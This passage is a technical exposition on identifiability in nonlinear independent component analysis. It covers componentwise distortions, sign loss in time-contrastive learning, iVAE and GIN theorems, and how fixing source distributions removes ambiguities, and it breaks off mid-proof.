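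| Condition | Old difference at s = (1, 1) | New difference at s̃ = (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| u_1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1/4, 0, −3/32, 0) |
| u_2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1/4, 0, −3/32) |
| u_3 | (−1, 0, −1, 0) | (−1/4, 0, 1/32, 0) |
| u_4 | (0, −1, 0, −1) | (0, −1/4, 0, 1/32) |

The determinant falls from 1 to 1/4,096, which matches the general formula's value of 1/(4·4)³. Because it is not zero, the assumption of variability still holds at this point, and the same calculation works at every other point.

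The new sources still belong to exponential families of order 2, with φ⁻¹(s̃) and its square as the sufficient statistics, but they are no longer Gaussian. In condition u_1 the first source has a median of 2 and a mean of 5, whereas a Gaussian's median and mean are equal. An analyst who knew that the sources were Gaussian could therefore reject the new model. Without that knowledge, the data give no basis for choosing among the original model, the new one and those produced by other choices of φ_1 and φ_2.

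### The group of allowed changes

Applying two allowed changes in a row again gives a reordering and one invertible function per source, and each change has an inverse. The changes therefore form a group, as the definition of identifiability by Buchholz and colleagues requires. Strictly, this holds if all the sources have the same range, such as the whole real line. The function tanh, which maps the line to the interval from −1 to 1, is just as undetectable, but only a change defined on that interval can follow it, and the assumption of variability must then apply to the values the new sources take.

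The order of swapping and distorting matters. Swapping two sources and then distorting the first coordinate distorts the original source 2, while distorting the first coordinate before swapping distorts source 1. In either case, the Jacobian of the combined change is a monomial matrix, which has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column. In linear ICA, a single monomial matrix describes the whole change, but in nonlinear ICA the non-zero entries can vary from point to point.

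Each change combines a permutation of the sources with a sign and an increasing function for each source. Five sources have 5! = 120 orders and 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, which gives 3,840 signed reorderings. Linear ICA with unit variances leaves only these 3,840 possibilities. In the nonlinear model, each of them can also be distorted gradually, because (1 − c)·s + c·φ(s) changes continuously from the identity to any increasing function φ as c goes from 0 to 1, and it is increasing throughout. No continuous path of invertible functions leads from s to −s. The function's value at 1 starts above its value at 0 and ends below it, so at some point the two are equal and the function is not invertible.

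### When the distortion is monotone

The count of 2⁵ directions requires each φ_i to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. If the source ranges over an interval, this follows from continuity and invertibility. If an invertible φ were neither, there would be three values a < b < c with φ(b) either above both φ(a) and φ(c) or below both. If φ(b) is above both, then by continuity φ takes any value between φ(b) and the larger of φ(a) and φ(c) at least twice, once between a and b and again between b and c, which contradicts invertibility. The same argument with the inequalities reversed covers the other case. A recovered coordinate therefore either keeps the order of the source's values for all observations or reverses it for all of them.

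A source that takes values on a circle, such as wind direction, has no order to preserve. Adding 90 degrees is continuous and invertible, but it turns 350 degrees into 80 and 10 into 100, so the larger bearing becomes the smaller one. This shift preserves only the sense of rotation, which a reflection can reverse. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) allows sources of this type. It gives each source its own space, which may be curved or have several dimensions, and recovers the source up to an invertible transformation of that space.

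If a source's range has a gap, φ need not be monotone. For example, if the source takes values only in [0, 1] and [2, 3], φ can leave [0, 1] unchanged and reverse [2, 3] by s → 5 − s. This map is continuous and invertible on the values that occur.

Gaps can also undo the separation itself. Let s_1 lie between 0 and 1, and let s_2 be the sum of a position between 0 and 1 and a switch equal to 0 or 2, with position and switch independent given u. Now move the switch to the other source:

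s̃_1 = s_1 + switch,  s̃_2 = s_2 − switch.

The new sources are independent given u. Within each of the two regions that the sources occupy, the change only adds constants, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix everywhere in those regions. Yet s̃_1 depends on both old sources. Richer variation in u need not prevent this, because the separation proof fails at its last step. That step uses the pattern of the Jacobian to infer which old sources each new source depends on, and the inference requires a support without gaps.

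*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023), which restricts the mixing function and uses no auxiliary variable, distinguishes local from global disentanglement. Disentanglement is local if the Jacobian has the pattern of a permutation at each point, and global if each coordinate depends on a single source over the whole support. On a disconnected support, even the permutation can change between regions. The continuity argument in the separation proof rules this out only within a connected part, and Hälvä and colleagues use connectedness explicitly in the step from local to global disentanglement.

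*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) applies similar reasoning to hidden actions. A first theorem recovers the actions separately at each observation, up to a relabelling that may differ between observations. Continuity and connectedness then make the relabelling the same for all observations. To remove this remaining relabelling, the paper has to assume that the correct labels are known on part of the observation space.

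Even on a connected support, a coordinate that depends on one source near every point can depend on several over the whole region if the support bends. For example, in a U-shaped region with s_1 on the horizontal axis and s_2 on the vertical one, we can stretch the vertical scale in the right arm only, starting smoothly above the bend. Near any point the new coordinate depends on s_2 alone, but the same height now has a different value in each arm, so over the whole region the coordinate also depends on s_1. Such a region can arise in nonlinear ICA if the range of the sources changes with u. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) adds a condition on the support, aligned-connectedness, to exclude cases in which a constant permutation pattern is not enough. Matthes and colleagues require that the support have no holes and that every slice in which one source stays fixed be connected. The U fails the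 second condition because a horizontal slice through both arms is disconnected. Convex regions, including boxes, meet both conditions, so the problem does not arise when each source has a fixed interval as its range.

*Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* includes these exceptions in its definition of recovery. The order of the sources may differ between connected parts of the support, and if a part is not convex, the monotone scales may differ between its convex pieces. A continuous signal stays within one connected part, so the order cannot change during a recording, though it can differ between two recordings.

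An invertible map on an interval need not preserve or reverse order if it is discontinuous. For example, adding ½ to every value below ½ and subtracting ½ from the rest maps [0, 1) invertibly onto itself but swaps the low half with the high half. Discrete sources have the same problem. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (2024) recovers them up to a permutation of the sources and an invertible relabelling of each source's values. A source with four values has 24 relabellings, and only two of them keep or reverse a given order.

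### The intersection theorem

The converse proof depends on leaving both the source densities and the mixing function unrestricted. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, prove a general theorem that treats the two separately. They define a model as a set of generators (mixing functions) and a set of source distributions, where any generator can be paired with any distribution.

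A change A of the sources is compatible with the set of generators if A = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a for two generators f_a and f_b in the set. It is compatible with the set of distributions if it maps some distribution in that set to another, or to itself. By the theorem, the indeterminacies of the model are exactly the changes compatible with both sets.

The proof starts with two models that give x the same distribution. The map f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a then carries the first model's source distribution to the second's, so both sets allow it. Conversely, if both sets allow A = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a, then pairing f_a with the distribution that A starts from and f_b with the one it leads to gives two models with the same distribution of x. Xi and Bloem-Reddy require that every generator is invertible on its range, that all generators have the same range, and that the distribution of f(s) can be recovered despite any noise. They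 do not require continuity.

| Model | Allowed by the generators | Allowed by the distributions | Allowed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ICA | invertible matrices | changes that take independent non-Gaussian sources to such sources | permutation and rescaling |
| Factor analysis | invertible matrices | changes that preserve the standard Gaussian | rotations and reflections |
| Nonlinear ICA without u | all smooth invertible changes | changes that take independent sources to independent sources | permutation, componentwise distortion and false solutions that mix the sources |

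Xi and Bloem-Reddy explain why scale counts as a fundamental ambiguity in ICA but is ignored in factor analysis, an older linear model that fixes the sources as standard Gaussians. Rescaling a standard Gaussian changes its variance, so the result is no longer in the factor analysis model, whereas ICA puts no limit on the variance.

When data come from several known environments, such as the values of u, Xi and Bloem-Reddy intersect the sets of indeterminacies for all the environments. They conclude that each added environment shrinks the resulting set. But if the model allows every independent distribution in every environment, the sets are identical and intersecting them removes nothing. The set shrinks only for a particular true model, when a change must take that model's actual source distributions to allowed ones in all environments at once. In the workshop, the change from the two draws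 to their total and share does this by day but not at night.

A reordering or componentwise distortion of the sources is consistent with the model in every environment, so additional values of u can eliminate false solutions but cannot remove these two ambiguities. Removing them requires restricting the allowed generators or source distributions, for instance by fixing the distributions in advance.

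### Are these ambiguities trivial?

Several of the original papers treat the remaining indeterminacies as minor. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* refers to "inevitable component-wise monotonic transformations". *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020), which uses auxiliary variables in variational autoencoders, calls such changes "trivial transformations" and says they "may be inconsequential in many applications".

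Calling the distortion "inevitable" is correct when the source densities are unrestricted, as the converse shows, but too strong for the simplified model in the time-contrastive paper's main theorem. There the log density of a source in segment τ is only λ(τ)·q(s) plus a constant for that segment. A distortion φ adds the term −log |φ′(s)|, which does not depend on the segment. A model of this form can absorb that term only if log |φ′| is a multiple of q plus a constant, so it excludes most distortions.

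The same paper and *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* both liken the monotone transformation to the arbitrary constant in linear ICA. Neither mixes the sources, but the monotone transformation leaves much more undetermined. One known non-zero value of a source fixes the constant, but no finite number of known values fixes an increasing function. For example, s³ + s and 2s agree at −1, 0 and 1, but at 2 they equal 10 and 4. Known values do bound the values between them, so a dense calibration helps, but only over the range it covers.

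Whether the ambiguity is "inconsequential" depends on what someone does with the coordinate, so Xi and Bloem-Reddy define identifiability for a given task. In principle, a test of whether the source is independent of some measured variable gives the same answer on any componentwise scale, but a comparison of averages may not. Suppose that in one condition a source is close to 0 half the time and close to 3 the other half, and in another it stays close to 2. The averages are about 1.5 and 2. After the distortion s³ + s they are about 15 and 10, so their order reverses, even though s³ + s is an increasing function and the data are the same.

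## Two ways the sign of a source is lost

A componentwise transformation can reverse the direction of an axis. If a source is an electric current that flows in either direction along a wire, the recovered coordinate may rise whenever the current falls. The loss is worse when a method returns only the strength of the current and not its direction. The table shows how each case affects four observations.

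| Source | After an axis reversal | After sample-wise sign loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −3 | 3 | 3 |

An axis reversal leaves one unknown sign per source. Knowing that the current was higher in one observation than in another is enough to determine the direction of the axis for all observations. Sample-wise sign loss leaves an unknown sign for every observation, so knowing the signs of some observations does not determine the signs of the others.

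Only the reversal is invertible, so only it belongs to the group of allowed changes. A model with |s| as its source could not generate the data, because it would have to produce two different observations from the same source values. Sample-wise sign loss is therefore never an ambiguity of the noise-free, invertible model. It arises when a method, such as time-contrastive learning, discards information in the data.

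### Classifying time segments

Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced time-contrastive learning in 2016, in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. The analyst cuts a time series into T segments and labels each observation with the number of its segment. A neural network computes n features h(x), as many as there are sources, and a classifier turns them into one score per segment,

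w_τ · h(x) + b_τ,

where w_τ is a list of n weights and b_τ is a constant. The score of segment 1 is fixed at 0. The analyst trains the network and the classifier together to guess the segment from x, then discards the classifier and keeps the features. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and segments of equal length, the best score for segment τ is log p_τ(x) − log p_1(x), where p_τ is the density of the data in that segment.

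The theorem assumes that the sources follow a modulated exponential family. In segment τ, the log density of source i is

λ_i(τ) · q(s_i) + a constant for that source and segment.

The function q is the same in every segment, and only the coefficient λ_i(τ) changes. If q(s) = −s²/2, each source is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. If q(s) = −|s|, each source has a Laplace distribution with an average absolute value of 1/λ. In both cases the segments differ only in how widely the source spreads around zero.

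The volume term of the mixing function cancels, as in the proof for auxiliary variables, which leaves

w_τ · h(x) + b_τ = Σ (λ_i(τ) − λ_i(1)) · q(s_i) + a constant for segment τ.

There is one such equation per segment. Together they read L·q(s) = W·h(x) + β, where row τ of the matrix L contains the differences λ_i(τ) − λ_i(1), row τ of W contains the weights w_τ, and β collects the constants. The theorem assumes that the n columns of L are linearly independent, which means that the spreads of the sources must not all change in step. L then has a pseudoinverse L⁺ with L⁺L = I, and multiplying by it gives

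q(s) = A·h(x) + d, with A = L⁺W and d = L⁺β.

A is invertible, because otherwise some weighted sum of the q(s_i) would be constant, which is impossible when each depends on a different source. The features therefore equal the q(s_i) up to an invertible linear map and a constant.

The first row of L is zero, so n sources need at least n+1 segments. A reviewer of *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* asked whether the theorem still holds if several segments share a distribution. It does, because repeated rows do not affect the linear independence of the columns, and the published version adds a note to this effect.

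For example, let two Laplacian sources have coefficients (1, 1) in the first segment, (2, 1) in the second and (1, 2) in the third. The best score is ln 2 − |s_1| for the second segment and ln 2 − |s_2| for the third, so each score depends on only one source. If the coefficients were (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), every score would depend only on |s_1| + |s_2|, and the classifier could not separate the sources.

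In general, each feature is a weighted sum of all the q(s_i), so linear ICA is needed to finish the separation. The q(s_i) are non-Gaussian, as linear ICA requires, because q has an upper limit and a Gaussian variable has none. Linear ICA also requires the q(s_i) to be independent over the whole recording. Independence within each segment does not guarantee this, because if two sources are strong in the same segments, a large |s_1| makes a large |s_2| more likely. The preprint omits this condition, and the published version adds the assumption that the coefficients λ_i(τ) are random and independent across sources. An analyst who doubts that assumption could run linear ICA within a single segment, where the sources are independent, but this would use less data.

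### Why the result is folded

Linear ICA returns q(s_i), and both q(s) = −s²/2 and q(s) = −|s| have the same value at s and −s. The recovered coordinate therefore depends on the source's magnitude but not its sign. In the Laplacian example, the score for the second segment is −0.31 at both s_1 = 1 and s_1 = −1.

The network has to give different observations the same features. In the s³ + s example, the mixing function is x_1 = s_1 + s_2² and x_2 = s_1 + s_2 + s_2².

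| Sources | Reading | Absolute values of the sources |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, 1) |

All four readings get the same feature vector. With 20 sources, more than a million different observations (2²⁰) can share one.

The sign is lost because of the shape of q, whether or not the source is symmetric. The model allows a fixed baseline term in the log density, which could make positive values more common than negative ones in every segment. That term cancels when the classifier compares segments, so the method still returns only q(s). The sign is kept in the workshop example because the statistic is the power draw itself. It is also kept if the mean of a Gaussian source changes along with its variance, because s is then a second sufficient statistic. Variational autoencoders have the same problem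 when their sufficient statistics are not monotone.

The 2016 paper also proposes a pair of statistics that keeps the sign, −max(s, 0) and −max(−s, 0). They turn 2 into (−2, 0) and −2 into (0, −2). The network then needs 2n features, and ordinary linear ICA no longer fits because the two statistics of one source depend on each other. The preprint asserted that the proof carries over, but a reviewer thought the proof looked "significantly harder", and the published version leaves the details to a later paper. Hyvärinen and colleagues supplied the first part of the proof in 2019 with a theorem that recovers any number of statistics per source up to an invertible matrix. They also point out that their general theorem, which uses the assumption of variability, involves no squaring. That theorem instead requires the learned function h to be invertible, and it does not cover sources whose spread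 alone changes in the way described here.

### Recovering the sign

The second corollary in the 2016 paper shows how to unfold the coordinate. It assumes that q is a strictly monotone function of |s|, as both examples are, so that q has its maximum at s = 0. Adding a suitable constant to q makes that maximum 0.

Linear ICA does not determine the sign of its output, so the analyst may recover −q(s_i) instead of q(s_i). This ambiguity is separate from the sign of s_i and is easy to resolve. If s_i ranges over the whole real line, q(s_i) is bounded above but not below, so an output that is bounded below instead has the wrong sign.

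The observations at which q(s_i) = 0 are those with s_i = 0. They form a surface that divides the data space into two halves, one with s_i > 0 and the other with s_i < 0. In one half, define the new coordinate as q(s_i), and in the other as −q(s_i). The result is

s̃_i = c · sign(s_i) · q(s_i), with c = 1 or c = −1,

which is a strictly monotone function of s_i.

In the example with four readings, s_1 is zero along the curve x_1 = (x_2 − x_1)², and s_2 is zero along the line x_1 = x_2. These curves cut the plane into four regions, each containing one of the four readings. The analyst can locate the curves without knowing the mixing function, because one of the two folded coordinates reaches its maximum along each curve.

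The argument relies on the mixing function being continuous and invertible. Along a path through the data space, s_i cannot change sign without passing through zero. Choosing a sign for one observation therefore fixes the sign for every observation in the same half, since we can reach them all without crossing the surface. The other half must have the opposite sign, because giving both halves the same sign would bring back the folded coordinate. We can still choose which half to call positive, so the unknown signs, one for every observation, reduce to a single c for each source, which is an axis reversal.

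The paper calls this recovery "slightly counterintuitive", since q(s_i) does not contain the sign of s_i. Recovery is possible because the analyst still has x, which determines the sign, and uses q(s_i) only to find the boundary.

Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that this step "may be very difficult to implement in practice". One difficulty is that, if the sources are continuous, the chance that an observation lies exactly on the surface is zero, so the analyst has to infer the surface's position from observations with small |s_i|. With 20 sources the surface has 19 dimensions, and the observations near it are sparse. If the estimated surface has a hole, a path through the hole connects the two halves, and the analyst may assign the wrong sign to an entire region.

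### One reversal for each connected piece

If the support is connected, a recovered coordinate that reverses the sign of its source does so for every observation, because its slope with respect to the source cannot change sign along a path without reaching zero. No path joins disconnected pieces of a support, so this argument does not rule out a reversal on some pieces and not on others.

*Where Latents Belong and How They Flow* (2026) illustrates this for the order of the sources, with two disconnected regions of which only one has a swap. A reversal can differ between pieces in the same way. Suppose s_1 is symmetric about zero in every segment, while s_2 takes values only between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. Keep s_2 as it is, and define

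s̃_1 = s_1 if s_2 > 0,  s̃_1 = −s_1 if s_2 < 0.

Because s_1 is symmetric, s̃_1 has the same distribution whatever the sign of s_2. The new sources are therefore independent in every segment and have the same densities as the old ones, so both fit the data equally well. The second corollary does not rule out the new sources either, because the data form two separate clouds, each with its own surface where s_1 = 0, and nothing links the positive half of one cloud to the positive half of the other.

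The correlation between s_1 and s̃_1 is 1 in one cloud and −1 in the other. Over a whole segment, it is 0 if s_2 is positive half the time and 0.6 if s_2 is positive 80 per cent of the time. Someone who checked the direction of the axis in only one cloud would get the sign of s_1 wrong in the other. Unlike a folded coordinate, s̃_1 still allows full recovery of s_1, because the sign of s_2 shows which cloud an observation belongs to.

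### The 2016 simulation and later results

Hyvärinen and Morioka tested time-contrastive learning on 20 Laplacian sources in segments of 512 observations. They drew the standard deviation of each source in each segment at random between 0 and 1, and used between 8 and 512 segments. A random neural network with one to five layers mixed the sources, and one layer amounted to linear mixing. The learning network had as many layers as the mixing network, and its output units took absolute values, which relied on knowing that q(s) = −|s|.

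After a final linear ICA step, the researchers correlated the results with the true q(s_i), the absolute values of the sources. They compared time-contrastive learning with a linear method based on changing variances, a kernel-based nonlinear method and a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore corrupted data. For a fair comparison, they also took absolute values of the other methods' outputs. Time-contrastive learning recovered the absolute values reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while the other methods failed. The linear method did very well when the mixing was linear. Accuracy rose with the number of segments and fell with the number of layers.

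For a source that is symmetric about zero, s and |s| have a correlation of 0, so a perfect recovery of |s| would have scored 0 against the sources themselves. The simulation supports the theorem and the linear ICA step, but it does not test the recovery of signs. The settings with 8 and 16 segments also have fewer than the 21 segments that the theorem requires for 20 sources. The paper attributes the improvement with more segments to the larger amount of data, but the greater variety of spreads may also have contributed. The method received the true segment boundaries. One reviewer worried about how to choose segments for real data, and in the paper's brain-imaging experiment the researchers had to set the segment length from prior knowledge.

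Later methods can avoid folding by building the unmixing function from invertible layers. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) compares several methods, though not time-contrastive learning, on nonlinear mixtures of five synthetic Gaussian sources with known segments. It reports the MCC between the recovered coordinates and the sources, without first taking the sources' absolute values.

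| Method | 200 observations per segment | 1,000 observations per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder with segment labels | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| GIN, an invertible network that preserves volume | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| New method, which adds invertible layers one at a time | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| New method, refining a network designed with knowledge of the mixing structure | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The last row uses information an analyst would not have in practice. Without that information, recovery is far from complete even for five sources, and five times as much data makes little difference. These scores also can't be used to detect an axis reversal, because the MCC ignores the sign of each correlation.

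## What assuming a source distribution does to the scale

An analyst who knew that the sources were Gaussian could have rejected the distortion s³ + s. In general, a distortion φ remains possible only if the model allows the density of φ(s) in every condition, so a model that allows fewer densities leaves fewer distortions possible.

### One source with a known distribution

Suppose a method has already separated the sources, and the analyst knows the exact distribution of one of them, s. Let F(t) be the probability that s is at most t, and assume that the range of s is an interval on which F is continuous and strictly increasing. The recovered coordinate is φ(s) for some continuous, invertible φ, and the analyst requires it to have the distribution F too. Because φ is continuous and invertible on an interval, it is either increasing or decreasing.

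If φ is increasing, then φ(s) ≤ φ(t) exactly when s ≤ t. The two events have the same probability, so F(φ(t)) = F(t), and therefore φ(t) = t.

If φ is decreasing, then φ(s) ≤ φ(t) exactly when s ≥ t. This gives F(φ(t)) = 1 − F(t), and therefore φ(t) = F⁻¹(1 − F(t)).

The only two maps that remain are the identity and one that swaps each value with the value at the mirror-image percentile. For a standard Gaussian source the second map is −s, and for a uniform source between 0 and 1 it is 1 − s. For the first machine in the workshop, whose draw by day is exponential with mean 1, it is −ln(1 − e^(−s)), which swaps 1.84, the 84th percentile, with 0.17, the 16th.

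A known distribution thus fixes the unit, the zero point and the shape of the scale, and leaves at most an axis reversal. A second condition can remove the reversal. At night the first machine draws 3 on average, and the only decreasing map that preserves that distribution is −3·ln(1 − e^(−s/3)). This map sends a draw of 1 to 3.78, while the daytime map sends it to 0.46, so no decreasing map preserves both distributions and only the identity is left. But if a Gaussian source always has mean 0 and only its variance changes, −s preserves its distribution in every condition, so adding conditions does not remove the reversal.

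Knowing the source distributions may not be enough to determine the order of the sources. Xi and Bloem-Reddy use the fact that exactly one increasing map, F_1⁻¹(F_2(s)), carries one continuous distribution to another. In a single condition, this map turns source 2 into a coordinate with the distribution of source 1, so even an analyst who knows both distributions cannot tell which source is which. With several conditions, the same map has to work in all of them. The second machine has the same distribution on both shifts, and so does any function of it, so no single map can reproduce the first machine's distributions, which differ between shifts.

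All of this assumes that the sources have already been separated, which the right distributions don't guarantee. In the workshop example, the false sources t_1 and t_2 each mixed the two machines but still had exactly the right exponential distributions.

### The identifiable variational autoencoder

An analyst rarely knows a hidden variable's exact distribution. A weaker assumption is that it belongs to a certain family, with unknown parameters that depend on u. Khemakhem and colleagues built their 2020 method, the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE), on an assumption of this kind. Its encoder estimates the hidden variables from an observation, its decoder rebuilds the observation, and its prior is the density that the model assigns to the hidden variables. The usual prior is the same for every observation. In iVAE it depends on u and has the form of an exponential family:

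log p(s_i | u) = log Q_i(s_i) + λ_i1(u)·T_i1(s_i) + ... + λ_ik(u)·T_ik(s_i) − log Z_i(u).

The functions T_i1, ..., T_ik are the sufficient statistics of source i, and the λ's are their coefficients. Q_i is a baseline that does not depend on u, and Z_i(u) makes the density integrate to 1. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the coefficients together to maximise a lower bound on the likelihood of x given u. The model also allows noise in the observations and fewer sources than observed variables.

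The first theorem compares two such models that give x the same distribution at every value of u. Each has its own mixing function, statistics and coefficients, and a tilde marks those of the second. Write the log density of x in both models, and subtract the equation for u_0 from the equation for another value u_j. The baselines and volume terms cancel, as they do in time-contrastive learning, which leaves

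(λ(u_j) − λ(u_0)) · T(s) = (λ̃(u_j) − λ̃(u_0)) · T̃(s̃) + a constant for u_j.

With n sources and k statistics per source, the vector T(s) has nk entries, so solving for it takes nk equations. The theorem assumes that there are nk+1 values of u for which the nk differences λ(u_j) − λ(u_0) are linearly independent. Then

T(s) = A·T̃(s̃) + c,

where A is an nk×nk matrix and c is a constant vector. A is invertible provided that the statistics of each source are linearly independent on every set of positive length. Five sources need 6 values of u if each has one statistic, and 11 if each has two. Xi and Bloem-Reddy later showed that this equation comes from the exponential form of the prior alone. It would hold even if the sources were dependent given u or the mixing function were not smooth.

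At this stage A may still combine statistics of different sources. Two further theorems in the 2020 paper give conditions under which it does not.

One result covers sources with two or more statistics each. If the statistics are twice differentiable and the mixing function has all its second cross derivatives, the matrix A is a block permutation, so it relates the statistics of each source to those of a single source in the other model. The proof takes second derivatives of the equation, much like the proof for auxiliary variables.

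The other covers sources with one statistic each, and requires that the statistic not be monotone and that the mixing function have continuous first derivatives. Two sources with the statistic s² show why this is enough. The equation for the first source is

s_1² = a·s̃_1² + b·s̃_2² + c.

In the plane of s̃_1 and s̃_2, the left-hand side reaches its minimum, 0, along a curve, because s_1 = 0 is a single constraint on two variables. The right-hand side would reach its minimum at only one point if a and b were both positive, and would have no minimum if either were negative. So one of a and b is zero and the other is positive, and s_1 depends on only one coordinate.

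These theorems separate the sources, but they don't narrow the scale unless we fix the statistics in advance. Otherwise, for any distortion φ, the second model can use the statistics T̃ = T ∘ φ⁻¹, and the equation holds with A equal to the identity and c = 0.

In practice, iVAE fixes the sufficient statistics, because Khemakhem and colleagues chose a Gaussian prior whose mean and variance depend on the auxiliary variable u. They describe the exponential-family assumption as "not very restrictive" because such families can approximate any density. That argument applies to families with many freely chosen statistics, not to a Gaussian prior, which has two fixed ones.

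### Why changing means alone leave a rotation

Neither theorem covers a source whose only statistic is s itself, because s is monotone. Gaussian sources with constant variance and a changing mean are of this kind. Suppose two such sources have variance 1 in each of three conditions, and consider the rotated pair (s_1 − s_2)/√2 and (s_1 + s_2)/√2.

| Condition | Means of the sources | Means of the rotated pair |
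|---|---|---|
| u_0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| u_1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| u_2 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

The three conditions satisfy the first theorem, so any alternative Gaussian model of this type can differ only by an invertible matrix and a constant. The rotated pair is still a valid alternative. Its members are independent Gaussians with variance 1 in every condition, the model can learn their means, and a new mixing function that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same data. Further conditions of the same kind do not rule out the rotation, because they only add more means, which can be rotated too.

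A change in variance breaks the symmetry. If the variance of s_1 falls to ½ in a fourth condition while that of s_2 stays at 1, the rotated pair has a covariance of −0.25 in that condition. The analyst can then reject this rotation and every other rotation that is not a multiple of 90 degrees.

Khemakhem and colleagues say that the same problem affects non-negative sources with exponential distributions. Their proof requires rotation to leave the baseline Q unchanged, but rotation does change Q for non-negative sources, because Q is zero wherever a source would be negative. A rotation by 45 degrees makes (s_1 − s_2)/√2 negative whenever s_2 is larger than s_1. The two rotated components are also dependent, because the difference of two positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Linear ICA can use that dependence to find the right axes, as it does in the workshop with three shifts.

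### From a family of densities to a scale

If the mean and variance of Gaussian sources both change, a Gaussian model recovers each source up to an affine map. Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe (2020), in *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-Flow Networks (GIN)*, proved this for an invertible network with a Gaussian prior. Let y_1, y_2, ... be the recovered coordinates. A Gaussian source has the statistics s and s², so the equation T(s) = A·T̃(y) + c splits into

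s_i = Σ a_ij·y_j + Σ b_ij·y_j² + c_i,
s_i² = Σ d_ij·y_j + Σ e_ij·y_j² + g_i.

The square of the first line has to equal the second. Squaring the first line produces a term b_ij²·y_j⁴ for each coordinate. The second line has no fourth powers, so every b_ij is zero. Squaring what is left produces the terms 2·a_ij·a_il·y_j·y_l. The second line has no products of different coordinates, so at most one a_ij in each row is non-zero. Hence

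s_i = a·y_j + b

for a single j, where a is not zero. The same few lines of algebra separate the sources and exclude every nonlinear distortion. They leave the unit, the zero point and the direction of each axis undetermined. Sorrenson and colleagues also allow more coordinates than sources, and show that the surplus coordinates contain no information about the sources.

If the sources always have mean 0 and only their variances change, the equation for a separated source is s² = a·y². Then s is √a·y or −√a·y, so the zero point is fixed as well. Apart from a possible axis reversal, y keeps the sign of s, unlike the result of time-contrastive learning.

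Once the sources are separated, the affine result also follows from the argument about a single source. Only one increasing map and one decreasing map take one Gaussian distribution to another, and both are affine. A single condition is therefore enough to fix the shape of the scale, and the other conditions serve to separate the sources.

Sorrenson and colleagues extend their argument, in less detail, to other families with two statistics. In each case, the change that remains undetermined turns members of the family into members of the same family.

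| Assumed family | Source in terms of the recovered coordinate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | a·y + b |
| Log-normal | c·y^a |
| Gamma | a·y |
| Inverse gamma | a·y |
| Beta | y or 1 − y |

A gamma variable, such as a waiting time, is positive. Doubling it gives another gamma variable, but adding 2 does not, because the result starts at 2 instead of 0. Assuming a gamma distribution therefore fixes the zero point but not the unit. A beta variable lies between 0 and 1, so assuming a beta distribution fixes both the zero point and the unit, and the only remaining ambiguity is the reversal from x to 1 − x.

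For the inverse Gaussian family, the paper lists both a·y and a/y as possibilities. a/y satisfies the equations for the statistics s and 1/s. However, the reciprocal of an inverse Gaussian variable is not inverse Gaussian, because its density has a different baseline factor. A model that specifies the whole density would therefore exclude a/y.

### The simulations of 2020

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on artificial time series with 40 segments of 1,000 observations each, using the segment number as u. The sources were mostly Gaussian, with a mean and variance that changed from segment to segment. In some versions only the variance changed, and the sources were Gaussian or Laplacian. The researchers mixed the sources with a random neural network and added a little noise.

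With five sources and five observed variables, iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed to encourage disentanglement, the β-VAE and the β-TC-VAE, did not recover the sources well. The ordinary autoencoder differed from iVAE only in its prior, so the comparison isolates the effect of conditioning on u. iVAE's advantage grew as the number of sources increased from two to five.

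iVAE did slightly better than time-contrastive learning in a comparison using between 10 and 50 segments. In another test, the mean of a single observed variable changed strongly between segments, so a classifier could identify the segments from that variable alone, without unmixing anything. Time-contrastive learning classified the observations accurately but failed to recover the sources. iVAE, which has to fit the whole distribution of the data, did not fail in this way.

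A figure in the paper shows two sources recovered from five segments, the smallest number that the first theorem allows when each source has two statistics. Khemakhem and colleagues describe the match as correct up to "rotation and sign flip". The theorem for two statistics rules out any rotation other than a multiple of 90 degrees.

The paper takes a high MCC as evidence of recovery up to componentwise transformations. When the MCC uses Pearson correlation, a high score indicates somewhat more, because Pearson correlation also penalises nonlinear distortion. For a standard Gaussian source, the correlation between s and s³ + s is 0.85. A score above 0.95 therefore suggests that the coordinates were close to affine functions of the sources, as the result of Sorrenson and colleagues predicts when both the prior and the sources are Gaussian. Those runs used synthetic Gaussian sources, so they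 could not show what happens to the scale when the assumed family is wrong.

### Freezing the source distributions

iVAE learns the parameters of the source distributions, and that freedom is responsible for the affine map that remains. If a source has mean 0 and variance 1 in one condition, the model can equally well learn a mean of 32 and a variance of 3.24 there and adjust the decoder to match. Xi and Bloem-Reddy asked what happens if the analyst fixes the source distribution in each condition and trains only the decoder. They found that this can remove every ambiguity, including order and direction, with no restriction on the mixing function beyond invertibility.

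Their proof is short. Let h be a change of the sources that preserves the fixed density p_j in every condition j. By the formula for a change of variables,

p_j(h(s)) · |det J_h(s)| = p_j(s).

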